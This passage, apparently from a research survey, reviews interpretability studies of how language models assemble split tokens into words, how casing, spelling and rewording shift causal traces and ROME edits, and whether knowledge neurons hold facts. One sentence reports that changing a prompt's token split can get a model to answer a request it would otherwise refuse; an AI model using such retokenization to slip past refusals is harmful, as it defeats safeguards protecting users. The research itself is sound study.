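Model size, depth and training data do not separate the fast models from the slow ones. GPT-J and GPT-Neo 1.3B share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but for two-token words GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention in rotary models can select the preceding token in a single step, while the other models must first use absolute positions to identify it. They have not tested this explanation, and no experiment here changed only a model's position encoding.

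### Other evidence of where the pieces come together

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, had earlier found that when a word is split into pieces, the whole word becomes readable at the last piece. They split single-token words in Wikipedia text, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the closest match was often the original word from layer 8 onwards, and in layer 15 this was true for more than 80% of words.

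Both teams studied the same model and the same kind of split, but they measured different things. Busigin and Pinter found that by layer 2 the last piece holds enough information for later layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues found that the vector looks most like the word's entry in the vocabulary at layer 15. The information could easily be present at layer 2 in a form that doesn't resemble the vocabulary entry until much later. Researchers can therefore report that a model "represents" a word at layers about a dozen apart without disagreeing.

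Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the MLPs matter for recalling facts from split names. They prompted Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens. It answered 95% correctly with whole names and 88% with names split in two. Removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy on split names to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%.

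In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what information disappears as a model combines tokens into a word. They trained probes on ordinary text to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream, then applied them to the subjects of 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 7B completes correctly. At most tokens, the probes could still identify the preceding token after several layers, but at the last token of a subject their accuracy collapsed in the early layers, even for the current token. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, a representation of the film series seems to replace those of the separate tokens. The same collapse occurred at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia, and in Llama 3 8B. The model may still hold the token information in a form that the probes were not trained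 to detect, but the collapse occurs in roughly the layers where the patching experiments suggest that the model assembles words.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided choosing prompts altogether. They worked from the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In its first layer, the vector at each position is simply the token's vector $e$ plus the position's vector $p$, so the main part of the attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ expands into separate products:

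$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that an attention head uses to compare two positions. (The full score also has bias terms and a rescaling.) The first product depends only on the two tokens. For the token "iens", one head gives its highest score in the vocabulary to " sap", which makes "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", which makes "Aliens". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Together, the token and position terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

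Kamoda and colleagues say that this explains only part of detokenization. They have not found what stops the model from merging a token that is already a whole word with its neighbours. The weights also show where attention is likely to point, but they don't establish that detokenization happens. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching the full residual stream at layer 1 closed only 2.3% of Busigin and Pinter's gap.

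### Does the model look words up or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes each word continuously rather than retrieving a separate entry for it. The difference matters for facts because the model later looks up a fact using whatever word vector this step produces. If the model retrieves whole entries, an unusual split should either produce the full word or miss it. If it composes words continuously, an unusual split can produce part of the word, which may then match a fact's key only partly.

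Busigin and Pinter's main evidence comes from multiplying the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, the normal strength, then declined. They take the absence of a threshold to rule out discrete retrieval.

I would expect the same smooth curve from a lookup table, however.

The scaling happens after the MLP produces its output, so a factor of one half would also halve a retrieved entry. A better test would vary the MLP's input gradually, for example by blending the attention output for "poor" with that for "error", and check whether its output changes gradually or jumps from one word to the other.

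The two accounts are also closer than they appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may hold the same word in more than one layer. They contrast it with a key-value dictionary. Feucht and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from the tokens "pat" and "rolling", which is a reason to expect some kind of storage. But a model's weights can store such a combination without a separate entry for it.

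*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Gemma 2 and Aya, the sum of the vectors of a word's pieces aligns well with the whole word's vector, while Llama models follow a different pattern across their layers. A conclusion about how Llama 2 combines word pieces may therefore not hold for Gemma 2.

### Splitting text into single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split entire questions into single characters. The effect on accuracy varied greatly between models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

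| Model | Canonical accuracy | Change with characters | Highest word recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

The last column is the share of the question's canonical tokens that Yang and colleagues could read from the residual stream in the best layer. This share does not predict how much accuracy a model loses, since Qwen2.5 recovers the fewest tokens and loses the least accuracy. The timing of recovery is more informative, at least within a model family, where models that recover more words in early layers lose less accuracy.

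In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the canonical tokens are readable in the early layers, and most become readable later. Accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the directions for the recovered tokens starting at an early layer, but hardly changed when they started after the rise in readability. Starting early also means intervening in more layers, which may explain some of the larger drop. Still, the answer evidently does not depend most on the layers where words are easiest to read.

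When Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, the model recovered fewer words. This agrees with the role Busigin and Pinter found for early attention. Random splits into longer pieces produced similar recovery curves, so the process is not limited to single characters.

Jain and colleagues tested whether models learn this tolerance during training. They took programming problems, re-split each token with a probability of one half, and measured how far the residual stream at the end of the prompt moved from its value under the canonical tokenization. As OLMo 2 7B trained, this distance shrank at every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The last layer's measurement differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth there does not show that the model computes something new from the split.

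In another test, OLMo 2 7B received a retokenized passage followed by the same passage in canonical form. The retokenized copy reduced the model's average surprise at each canonical token from about 2.5 nats (units of information) to 0.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 94%. The model could therefore match almost every word across the two splits.

The split can still affect models that tolerate it. The more of the prompt Jain and colleagues re-split, the fewer programming problems OLMo 2 solved. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models register the meaning of a re-split prompt with or without instruction training, but only instruction-trained models continue the text fluently. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes that changing the split can also get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

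### What the delay does to a causal trace

In a causal trace, restoring the last subject token has little effect at a layer where the model has not yet combined the name's tokens, because later layers still have to draw on the earlier tokens, which remain corrupted by noise. The effect should therefore appear at later layers for names that take more layers to combine.

Suppose GPT-2 XL looks up a fact two layers after assembling the name. By Busigin and Pinter's figures, the lookup would then happen at layer 9 for two-token names and layer 19 for four-token names. An average over mostly two-token names would peak near layer 9, and an average over mostly four-token names near layer 19. A researcher comparing the two averages might conclude that the two sets of facts are located in different layers, when only the number of tokens in the names differs.

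This matters for the original evidence for ROME. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues' average trace peaked at layer 15 for the residual stream, and they edited layer 18. Four-token words in that model reach the 80% mark at layer 17, so some of the middle-layer effect in the average trace could come from assembling long names rather than recalling facts. Plotting the 1,000 prompts separately by the number of tokens in the subject would help distinguish the two.

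The problem is smaller in rotary models. Llama 2 7B takes four more layers to process a six-token word than a two-token word, which is less than the band of five layers that Hase and colleagues restore by default. Token count alone cannot explain a large shift in such a model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example from GPT-J. The effects, averaged over all prompts at the last subject token, peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for concrete instances of it. GPT-J takes only four more layers for a four-token word than for a two-token word, so something other than token count must cause at least part of the gap of about eleven layers.

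A delay of a few layers can still matter for an edit. Yan and colleagues computed their edits at layer 5 of Llama 2 7B. The model has largely assembled a two-token word by then, but a three-token word reaches the 80% mark only at that layer's output. The key for a longer name may therefore come from a partly assembled word, and splitting the same name differently could give quite a different key.

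### Names that have no single-token form

All of Busigin and Pinter's measurements require a single-token form of the word for comparison. This excludes most names of people, places and products, which are the usual subjects of editing benchmarks. "Space Needle", for example, has no single-token form, so it has no canonicity. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the same mechanism handles such names.

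Artificial splits may exaggerate the delay. In training, the tokenizer splits "Space Needle" into the same three tokens nearly every time, but it hardly ever splits "poor" into "po" and "or". Kamoda and colleagues found that the head that favours " sap" before "iens" generally gives higher scores to pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. The tokens in an artificial split would not get those higher scores.

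However, some natural names may be harder to assemble than any word in these experiments, because they can run over several words and many are rare. Kaplan and colleagues tested words that the tokenizer always splits. They took the vector from a word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B succeeded for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6% it failed whichever layer the vector came from. If a model never forms a single vector for a name, a lookup at the last subject token would have no complete key.

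Feucht and colleagues' results cover part of this gap because their CounterFact subjects are natural names. However, the results show only that information about the separate tokens becomes harder to read. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that could go further. It takes the vector at the last token of a name and, for each layer, trains a second vector that prompts the model to write out the full name. The method doesn't need a single-token form of the name, so researchers could use it to compare how many layers "Space Needle" and a longer name each require.

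## Experiments that change casing, spacing and spelling

Unlike retokenization, changing a name's casing changes its characters. If the model's answer or the causal trace changes when "PlayStation" is written as "PLAYSTATION", there are therefore three possible causes. The new form may be split into different tokens. It may be rare in the training text, so that the model has learned less about it regardless of how it is split. Or it may have a different meaning, as with the pronoun "us" and the country "US".

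Capital letters can also help show what a word means. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) reports that lowercasing text cut the F1 score of a system that finds names from 91.68 to 49.01 in the worst case. The loss was much smaller in German, which capitalises ordinary nouns as well as names.

Besides PlayStation, Play + Station (with no space before it) and PLAY + ST + ATION, Kaushal and Mahowald list several other forms of the name:

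| Form, after a space | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Playstation | Playstation |
| playstation | play + station |
| PLayStation | PL + ay + Station |

The last row shows a typing error caused by holding the shift key too long. ROME reads its key at the last token, which is different in most of the six forms of "PlayStation". In capitals, that token is a fragment that could end many other words. Misspellings also change how a word is split. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "doctro" into doct + ro.

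The leading space is easy to overlook. Rewording "The maker of PlayStation is" as "PlayStation is a product of" removes the space before "PlayStation", which changes how the tokenizer splits the name.

### Casing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether casing changes which layer tracing identifies, which neurons are linked to a fact, or what effect an edit has. Researchers who test edits usually vary other things. *SAKE* (2025), for example, uses aliases of the subject and prompts that cast doubt on the new fact.

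Some researchers deliberately hold casing fixed. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for the neurons that four models of about 7 billion parameters use to spell out a token. They tested only single lower-case tokens that begin with a space. This keeps the experiment well controlled, but leaves open whether the same neurons would be involved in spelling out an upper-case word split into two tokens, such as RUN + NING.

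Their probes are still relevant to how a model might use letters to connect two forms of a name. They identified a token's first letter from its input vector more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but did worse on later letters. In Llama 3 8B, the probes could read the later letters reliably only from a little before the middle layer onward. But the model was spelling out the token, so it may need fewer layers to recognise a familiar name in capitals.

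Casing probably gets little attention because it hardly affects some benchmark scores. Dillitzer and colleagues put whole prompts from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, into capitals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of the seven models that answer without reasoning first. Lower case changed it by less than half a point. However, a model can compute the same answer differently when the casing changes.

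Capitals change the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B. When Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised only the part of the prompt that held the answer, attention to that part rose most at layer 24 of 28. The hidden states there had an average cosine similarity of only 0.496 with those for normal casing. With alternating case (cOrReCt), the similarity was 0.341. These figures locate the largest response to unusual casing, but the model may compute its answer elsewhere. They are also hard to interpret, because a token-by-token comparison requires two versions with the same number of tokens, and capitals often change that number.

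Dillitzer and colleagues argue that letter case itself, rather than the number of tokens, attracts the extra attention. One of their reasons is that an answer in alternating case gained 2.44 points of attention in prompts with 10.8% more tokens than usual, and 2.75 points in prompts with only 4.4% more. But the answer is written the same way in both sets of prompts, which differ only in the casing of the surrounding text, so the comparison can't show that how the answer itself is split into tokens doesn't matter.

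Dillitzer and colleagues also ran a better control, using only sentences in which, they say, the change of case left the token numbers unchanged. They presumably mean the token count, since identical token IDs would have given the model the same input twice. Capitals still raised attention by 0.54 points, and alternating case raised it by 2.35. Casing therefore seems to affect attention even at a fixed token count, although the rarity of the new tokens could still be the reason.

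Experimenters who trace a fact through a prompt in capitals must also decide which capitalisation of the answer to count as correct. After "THE SPACE NEEDLE IS IN DOWNTOWN", the model may well predict "SEATTLE". If the experimenter measures only the probability of "Seattle", the trace will show a weak effect even though the model recalled the city. The model may set the case of the answer in a separate step from recalling the city. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes a vector that, when added to the residual stream in GPT-2 Medium's middle layers, makes the model capitalise whatever word it was about to predict.

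### Where models handle misspellings

Researchers have done more to locate where models handle misspellings, though this is different from locating where they compute a fact. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept the definitions that each model answered correctly with the most confidence, 5,000 for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 and 1,000 for Llama 3. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, which might give "a youneg swan".

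The misspelling changes the token count as well as the letters, since "young" is one token and "youneg" is two (you + neg). Tsuji and colleagues therefore added a control with the correct spelling and the same number of tokens, y + oung. For every neuron $n$ in the MLPs, they computed

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\big),$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation at the altered word and at the position from which the model predicts the answer. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons". A neuron that responds equally to any two-token version of "young" gets a score near zero.

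Few other designs separate the effect of changed letters from that of a changed split, and this one does so only partly. The split y + oung hardly ever appears in training, whereas you + neg is the canonical split of a misspelled string and also introduces an unrelated word, "you".

The typo neurons were in different places in different model families. Gemma 2 has many in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have many in the last fifth. All three also have many in the layers between. When Tsuji and colleagues inserted sixteen typos instead of one, Gemma 2 had fewer typo neurons in the early layers and more in the late ones. They consider sixteen unrealistically high, but the result shows that a site can depend on surface form, at least for sites involved in handling typos.

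It is less clear what these neurons do. Tsuji and colleagues switched them off in Gemma 2 and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows accuracy on correctly spelled and misspelled definitions.

| Model | Random neurons off: correct / misspelled | Typo neurons off: correct / misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
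| Gemma 2 9B | 99% / 96% | 93% / 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |

In the 2B model, removing the typo neurons lowered scores by 14 points more than removing random ones, both on correctly spelled text and on text with typos. In the 9B model, the difference was 6 points for both. These neurons evidently matter about as much for correct spelling as for typos, and Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they also help to process grammar or word structure in general. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

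The evidence for special attention heads is weaker still. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on misspelled definitions was 67% without the "typo heads" but 33% without the same number of random heads. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the random set may have included some unusually important heads.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tracked how five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters repair damaged input, across token positions as well as layers. Activity associated with repair appeared first at the damaged tokens, in early layers. In later layers it built up at undamaged tokens and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. This may explain some of the spread that Tsuji and colleagues found, because their score averages over the misspelled word and the answer position. A late-layer neuron with a high score could therefore be responding to an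 uncertain answer rather than to the misspelled word.

If models repair misspelled names in the same way, a trace or an edit confined to the last subject token would miss part of the computation. Some of the damage is already detectable in the first layer's output. Using that output alone, Garg and Beck's probe correctly predicted whether a prompt would fail or succeed about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

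Researchers also disagree on what makes a layer important for typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer where the hidden states for clean and misspelled prompts form the most clearly separated groups. *iLens* (2026) decodes the intended word at each layer, such as "major" from "majjor". The error may be most visible at a layer where the model has not recovered the word, so the two methods could easily choose different layers in the same model.

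### What bad splits do to answers

Other studies measure only what models answer. They can show that surface form affects the answer, but not that it changes where the model computes it.

Altıntaş and colleagues provide the best evidence that the tokenizer itself matters. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, identical except for their tokenizers, and tested them on the same altered questions. The models lost 11% of their accuracy on average when the questions contained English spelling and grammar errors. The loss ranged from 4% with a tokenizer that reads single bytes to 18% with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. Every model saw the same text, so the spelling alone can't explain this range. However, the main benchmark is built from only 40 simple questions, so small differences between tokenizers mean little.

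The TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least across all kinds of alteration, 17% on average. Its design limits how many token sequences can stand for one word, including when capitals or spaces change. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust, but the tokenizers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on seven datasets of ordinary, unaltered text to see whether the questions a model got wrong contained worse token splits. The paper's most successful measure of bad splitting was significantly higher for wrong answers in 17 of the 28 model-dataset pairs. Casing can cause such splits. For example, Mistral's tokenizer has a single token for "Hollywood" but divides "hollywood" into hol + ly + wood.

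But that measure depends on how unexpected each piece of a split word is in its context, so it also picks out rare words and odd phrasing. The number of split words and the total number of tokens in the text were each significant in only 12 combinations. In a Llama model, the relationship was reversed on two datasets, with more split words in the questions it answered correctly. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and their results don't show that the splits themselves hurt performance. Yang and colleagues found that some models lose only a few points even when every word is split into single characters.

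In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) ran more than 11,000 trials in which they asked open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model produced different tokens that spelled the same word, such as un + bel + ievable for "unbelievable" or H + IV for "HIV". Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that models can treat different token splits of the same word as different words.

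Some of these cases have simpler explanations. A bracket directly before a word takes the place of the space, so a model that merely copies "February" into or out of brackets may produce a different token for it. The experimenters also sampled the output partly at random, which will occasionally produce an unusual split. When they blocked the variant tokens, models often did make a real replacement, but a model that can't write the old word has few options other than writing a different one.

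### A design that separates case from token count

To find out whether casing moves a traced fact, researchers need forms of a name that differ in case but not in token count, and forms that differ in token count but not in case. "PlayStation" and "Playstation" are both single tokens after a space, and a researcher can retokenize each of them as two:

| | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual casing | PlayStation | Play + Station |
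| Changed casing | Playstation | Play + station |

The researcher would trace the same fact with all four versions in the same sentence and compare the traces at the last subject token. If the peak moved with the number of tokens, whatever the casing, the split would be the likely cause. If it moved with the casing while the number of tokens stayed fixed, the likely cause would be the letters or the rarity of the form.

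These experiments need a separate control for rarity, because "Playstation" is probably less common than "PlayStation" and the two-token versions hardly occur in training. With a model such as OLMo 2, whose training text is public, researchers could count each form and include names whose two casings are about equally common. They would also have to leave out pairs such as "us" and "US", which differ in meaning, use only facts that the model recalls in every version, and accept the answer in either casing.

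Single-token pairs are easier to find in some models than in others. For example, Gemma 2 has one token for "RUNNING", while Gemma 3 splits it in two. Training two models that differ only in their tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did, would take more compute but avoid the search for such pairs. The first model could use an ordinary tokenizer and the second a tokenizer like *UniCase* (2020), which splits a word at the same points in lower case, in capitals and with an initial capital. If capitals moved the traced layer only in the first model, the token split would be the likely cause.

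## Tracing the same fact through different phrasings

A user is more likely to reword a question than to type a name in capitals. Rewording can change only the words around the name and leave its tokens the same. Benz and colleagues traced two facts in GPT-2 XL through several such phrasings, all of which the model completed with the right city.

| Prompt | Layer where the trace peaked |
|---|---|
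| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

These are single prompts, and Benz and colleagues acknowledge that only a deeper study could settle the matter. They saw a similar spread with other facts. The peaks tended to fall in the same region of the model but not on the same layer, which fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of several middle MLPs could store a fact. If the tool restores ten MLPs at once, as they did, the bands behind all three Eiffel Tower peaks include layer 16. The prompt "Elon Musk was born in" is harder to fit into that region, because its trace pointed to layer 7, ten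 layers before the one the software edits by default.

Two of the prompts start with "The Eiffel Tower", and the activations at those words are identical in both because later words cannot affect them. Yet one trace peaked at layer 16 and the other at layer 20. If both peaks are at the last subject token, the model cannot have looked up the fact there in different MLPs. The difference must come from how the model processes the words after the name, or from the random noise if each trace used a different sample. For example, the later words in one prompt may take information from the name at an earlier layer. Restoring the name's activations above that layer would be too late to help, so that trace would peak earlier.

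Starting with "You can find the" is a bigger change, because the added words and the name's later position both alter the activations at the name. For both buildings, the peak came four layers earlier with this wording than with the first prompt in the table, but with only two pairs, that could easily be chance.

### A hint in the last word

GPT-2 XL's final step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same step at earlier layers to see which tokens already score highest. When Benz and colleagues did this, "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens at layer 3 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 2 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Both layers come long before the traces peak. Benz and colleagues suspect an early match between the words "downtown" and "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" to the start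 of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, though the trace still peaked at layer 14.

The noise corrupts only the name, so the hint from "downtown" still favours "Seattle" in the corrupted run, and the trace can detect only the part of the answer that depends on the name. The hint can't explain why the first two prompts peaked at different layers, since both contain it.

### Knowledge neurons

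Each MLP in GPT-2 XL contains thousands of neurons. Some researchers try to attribute a fact to a few of them, called *knowledge neurons*. Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2022, argued that two to five can be enough.

The usual method, integrated gradients, takes one prompt and one neuron. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in small steps (often 20) and adds up how strongly the probability $P$ of the right answer responds:

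$$\text{score} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is how much the answer's probability would drop if the researcher switched that neuron off. Neurons whose score passes a threshold count as knowledge neurons.

The score measures a neuron's role in one prompt, and it can miss neurons that can substitute for each other. If either of two neurons could supply the answer alone, both score low, because switching off just one changes little.

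### How far the neurons overlap between phrasings

If the neurons store the fact itself, different phrasings should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on 27,610 facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several templates for each kind of fact. A template is a sentence frame into which any name fits, such as "[X] was born in" or "[X] is originally from". For each fact they computed

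$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found under more than one phrasing}}{\text{number of neurons found under any phrasing}}.$$

Suppose three phrasings of a fact lead to the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Of the six neurons, A and B appear in more than one set, so the consistency is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score would count only A, which appears in every set. Chen and colleagues chose the more lenient score to allow for errors in finding the neurons. They called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1.

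| Model | Inconsistent facts, range over three methods | Inconsistent by all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60–61% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82–85% | 77% |

All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. However, the threshold for calling a fact "consistent" is generous, since even the facts that met it in Llama 3 8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

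The 27,610 facts are all of ParaRel except two relations that had no paraphrases, so they probably include many that the models haven't learned. For an unlearned fact, the method searches for the neurons behind an answer the model is unlikely to give, and it may find mostly noise. But Llama 3 8B has surely learned more of these facts than GPT-2 has, and a larger share of them is inconsistent in Llama 3 8B, so unlearned facts are unlikely to be the main cause of the inconsistency.

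The consistency score can also be low when a few neurons appear for every phrasing. Suppose eight phrasings lead to 20 neurons each, with the same 3 neurons appearing every time and the other 17 appearing for only one phrasing. The consistency is then 3/139, or about 0.02, although someone who wanted to edit the fact would have three reliable targets.

Chen and colleagues also erased facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

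| Neurons erased | Success on the original phrasing | Success on other phrasings | Unrelated facts intact | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found with one phrasing | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Those found with any phrasing | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across phrasings | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

For consistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing worked about equally well on that phrasing (28%) and on others (30%), but for inconsistent facts, the neurons mattered mostly for the phrasing used to find them.

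Chen and colleagues therefore propose "query localization", the idea that for many facts the neurons are associated with the phrasing of the question rather than with the fact itself. They also propose that attention selects which neurons to use. When they reduced the strongest attention scores, activity fell in the neurons for the current phrasing but hardly changed in those for other phrasings.

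The last row of the table is evidence against the strongest version of this proposal, that an inconsistent fact has no neurons in common between phrasings. If that were true, there would be no steady neurons to find, and erasing them would not have worked on 30% of other phrasings. Llama 3 8B seems to use some of the same neurons for a fact across many phrasings, along with a larger number that depend on the wording. Even on the original phrasing, about two-thirds of the erasures failed, so the chosen neurons were often not the only source of the answer.

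### Knowledge or patterns of words

The neurons that depend on the wording may not hold facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same kind of search on grammar. They looked in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, for the neurons that lead it to choose "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun. They tested 283 pairs of one of these words and a noun, each in 1,000 sentences. One neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

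Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words such as "several" less likely. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which tends to come before plural nouns but can describe a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to respond to which words occur together rather than to a rule of grammar. Editing such neurons also had little effect on the outcome, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

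Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. In one of their examples, a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". If they are right, we should expect different phrasings to lead to different neurons, because each phrasing has its own word patterns that favour the answer.

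However, their results also suggest that a few neurons in BERT can matter under most phrasings of a fact. For each fact, the search raises or lowers the share of prompts in which a neuron must score highly until two to five neurons remain. For six kinds of ParaRel fact, that share averaged between 52% and 81%.

Niu and colleagues found these neurons in the topmost layers for both facts and grammar, while causal tracing by Meng and colleagues points to the middle layers for facts. Neurons so close to the output may help choose the answer's wording after the model has retrieved the fact, which would make them especially sensitive to phrasing.

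### Pooling phrasings and languages

Researchers can reduce the influence of any one phrasing by pooling many. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *One Mind, Many Tongues* for 7,849 facts in seven languages, using more than 170,000 prompts. They scored each neuron under every phrasing, then averaged the scores and subtracted a penalty for how much they varied. They did the same across languages, so a neuron ranked highly only if its scores were consistently high across both phrasings and languages.

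Pooling phrasings made more difference than pooling languages. Cao and colleagues switched off or amplified the chosen neurons in Llama 3 8B and measured the effect on its answers. The effect was 84.5% as large as with the full method when they chose neurons using only one phrasing per language, and 92.5% as large when they kept all the phrasings but replaced the pooling of languages with a simple intersection.

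Their erasure tests are much less convincing. In Llama 3 8B, averaged over languages, erasing the pooled neurons succeeded in 68% of cases, but erasing the same number of random neurons succeeded in 41%. Only 10% of answers to unrelated questions survived the erasure of the pooled neurons, and 7% survived the erasure of random ones. Erasure that damages the model this much can remove a fact even if the fact wasn't located in the erased neurons.

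### Recalled, inferred or guessed

Wording can also change how a model arrives at an answer. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM that sorts prompts into four groups by how the model arrives at its answer, before tracing them. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Here are the groups, with examples from GPT-2 XL.

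| Group | Example and completion | How they selected it | Where the trace was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | Popular subject, correct answer under at least five templates, no sign of a shortcut | Middle MLPs at the last subject token |
| Shortcut | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan* | Invented name, same answer under at least five templates | No decisive position |
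| Guess | Joseph Clay was originally from *Ohio* | Little-known subject, answer given under only one template | Late MLPs at the last token of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Walker added an immense amount of material to the *book* | Wikipedia sentence that does not ask for a fact | Late MLPs at the last token of the prompt |

Only the recall group clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in equal parts, the average trace looked much like the original one, even though the shortcuts and guesses, two-thirds of the prompts, did not show the pattern on their own. Averaging can therefore make it look as if a model looks up facts in its middle MLPs for a whole set of prompts when it does so for only a minority.

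A different method, blocking attention from the last position to the name, also separated the groups. It lowered the answer's probability by up to about 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text.

They detected shortcuts with three tests. The first looked for answers that repeat part of the name, such as "Hell" as the origin of the invented Olre Hellspirit. The second checked whether the sound of the name suggests the answer, by asking the model in which country or city the name is common. The third checked whether the wording suggests the answer, by replacing the name with "He", "She" or "It" and seeing whether the model still ranked the same answer highly. By these tests, 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that researchers often use to trace GPT-2 XL might not require recall. The wording alone could suggest the answer in 335 of them, the name alone in 155, and both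 in 20. In one of these prompts, a person professionally plays the sport of "ice", so "hockey" is the obvious continuation whoever the person is.

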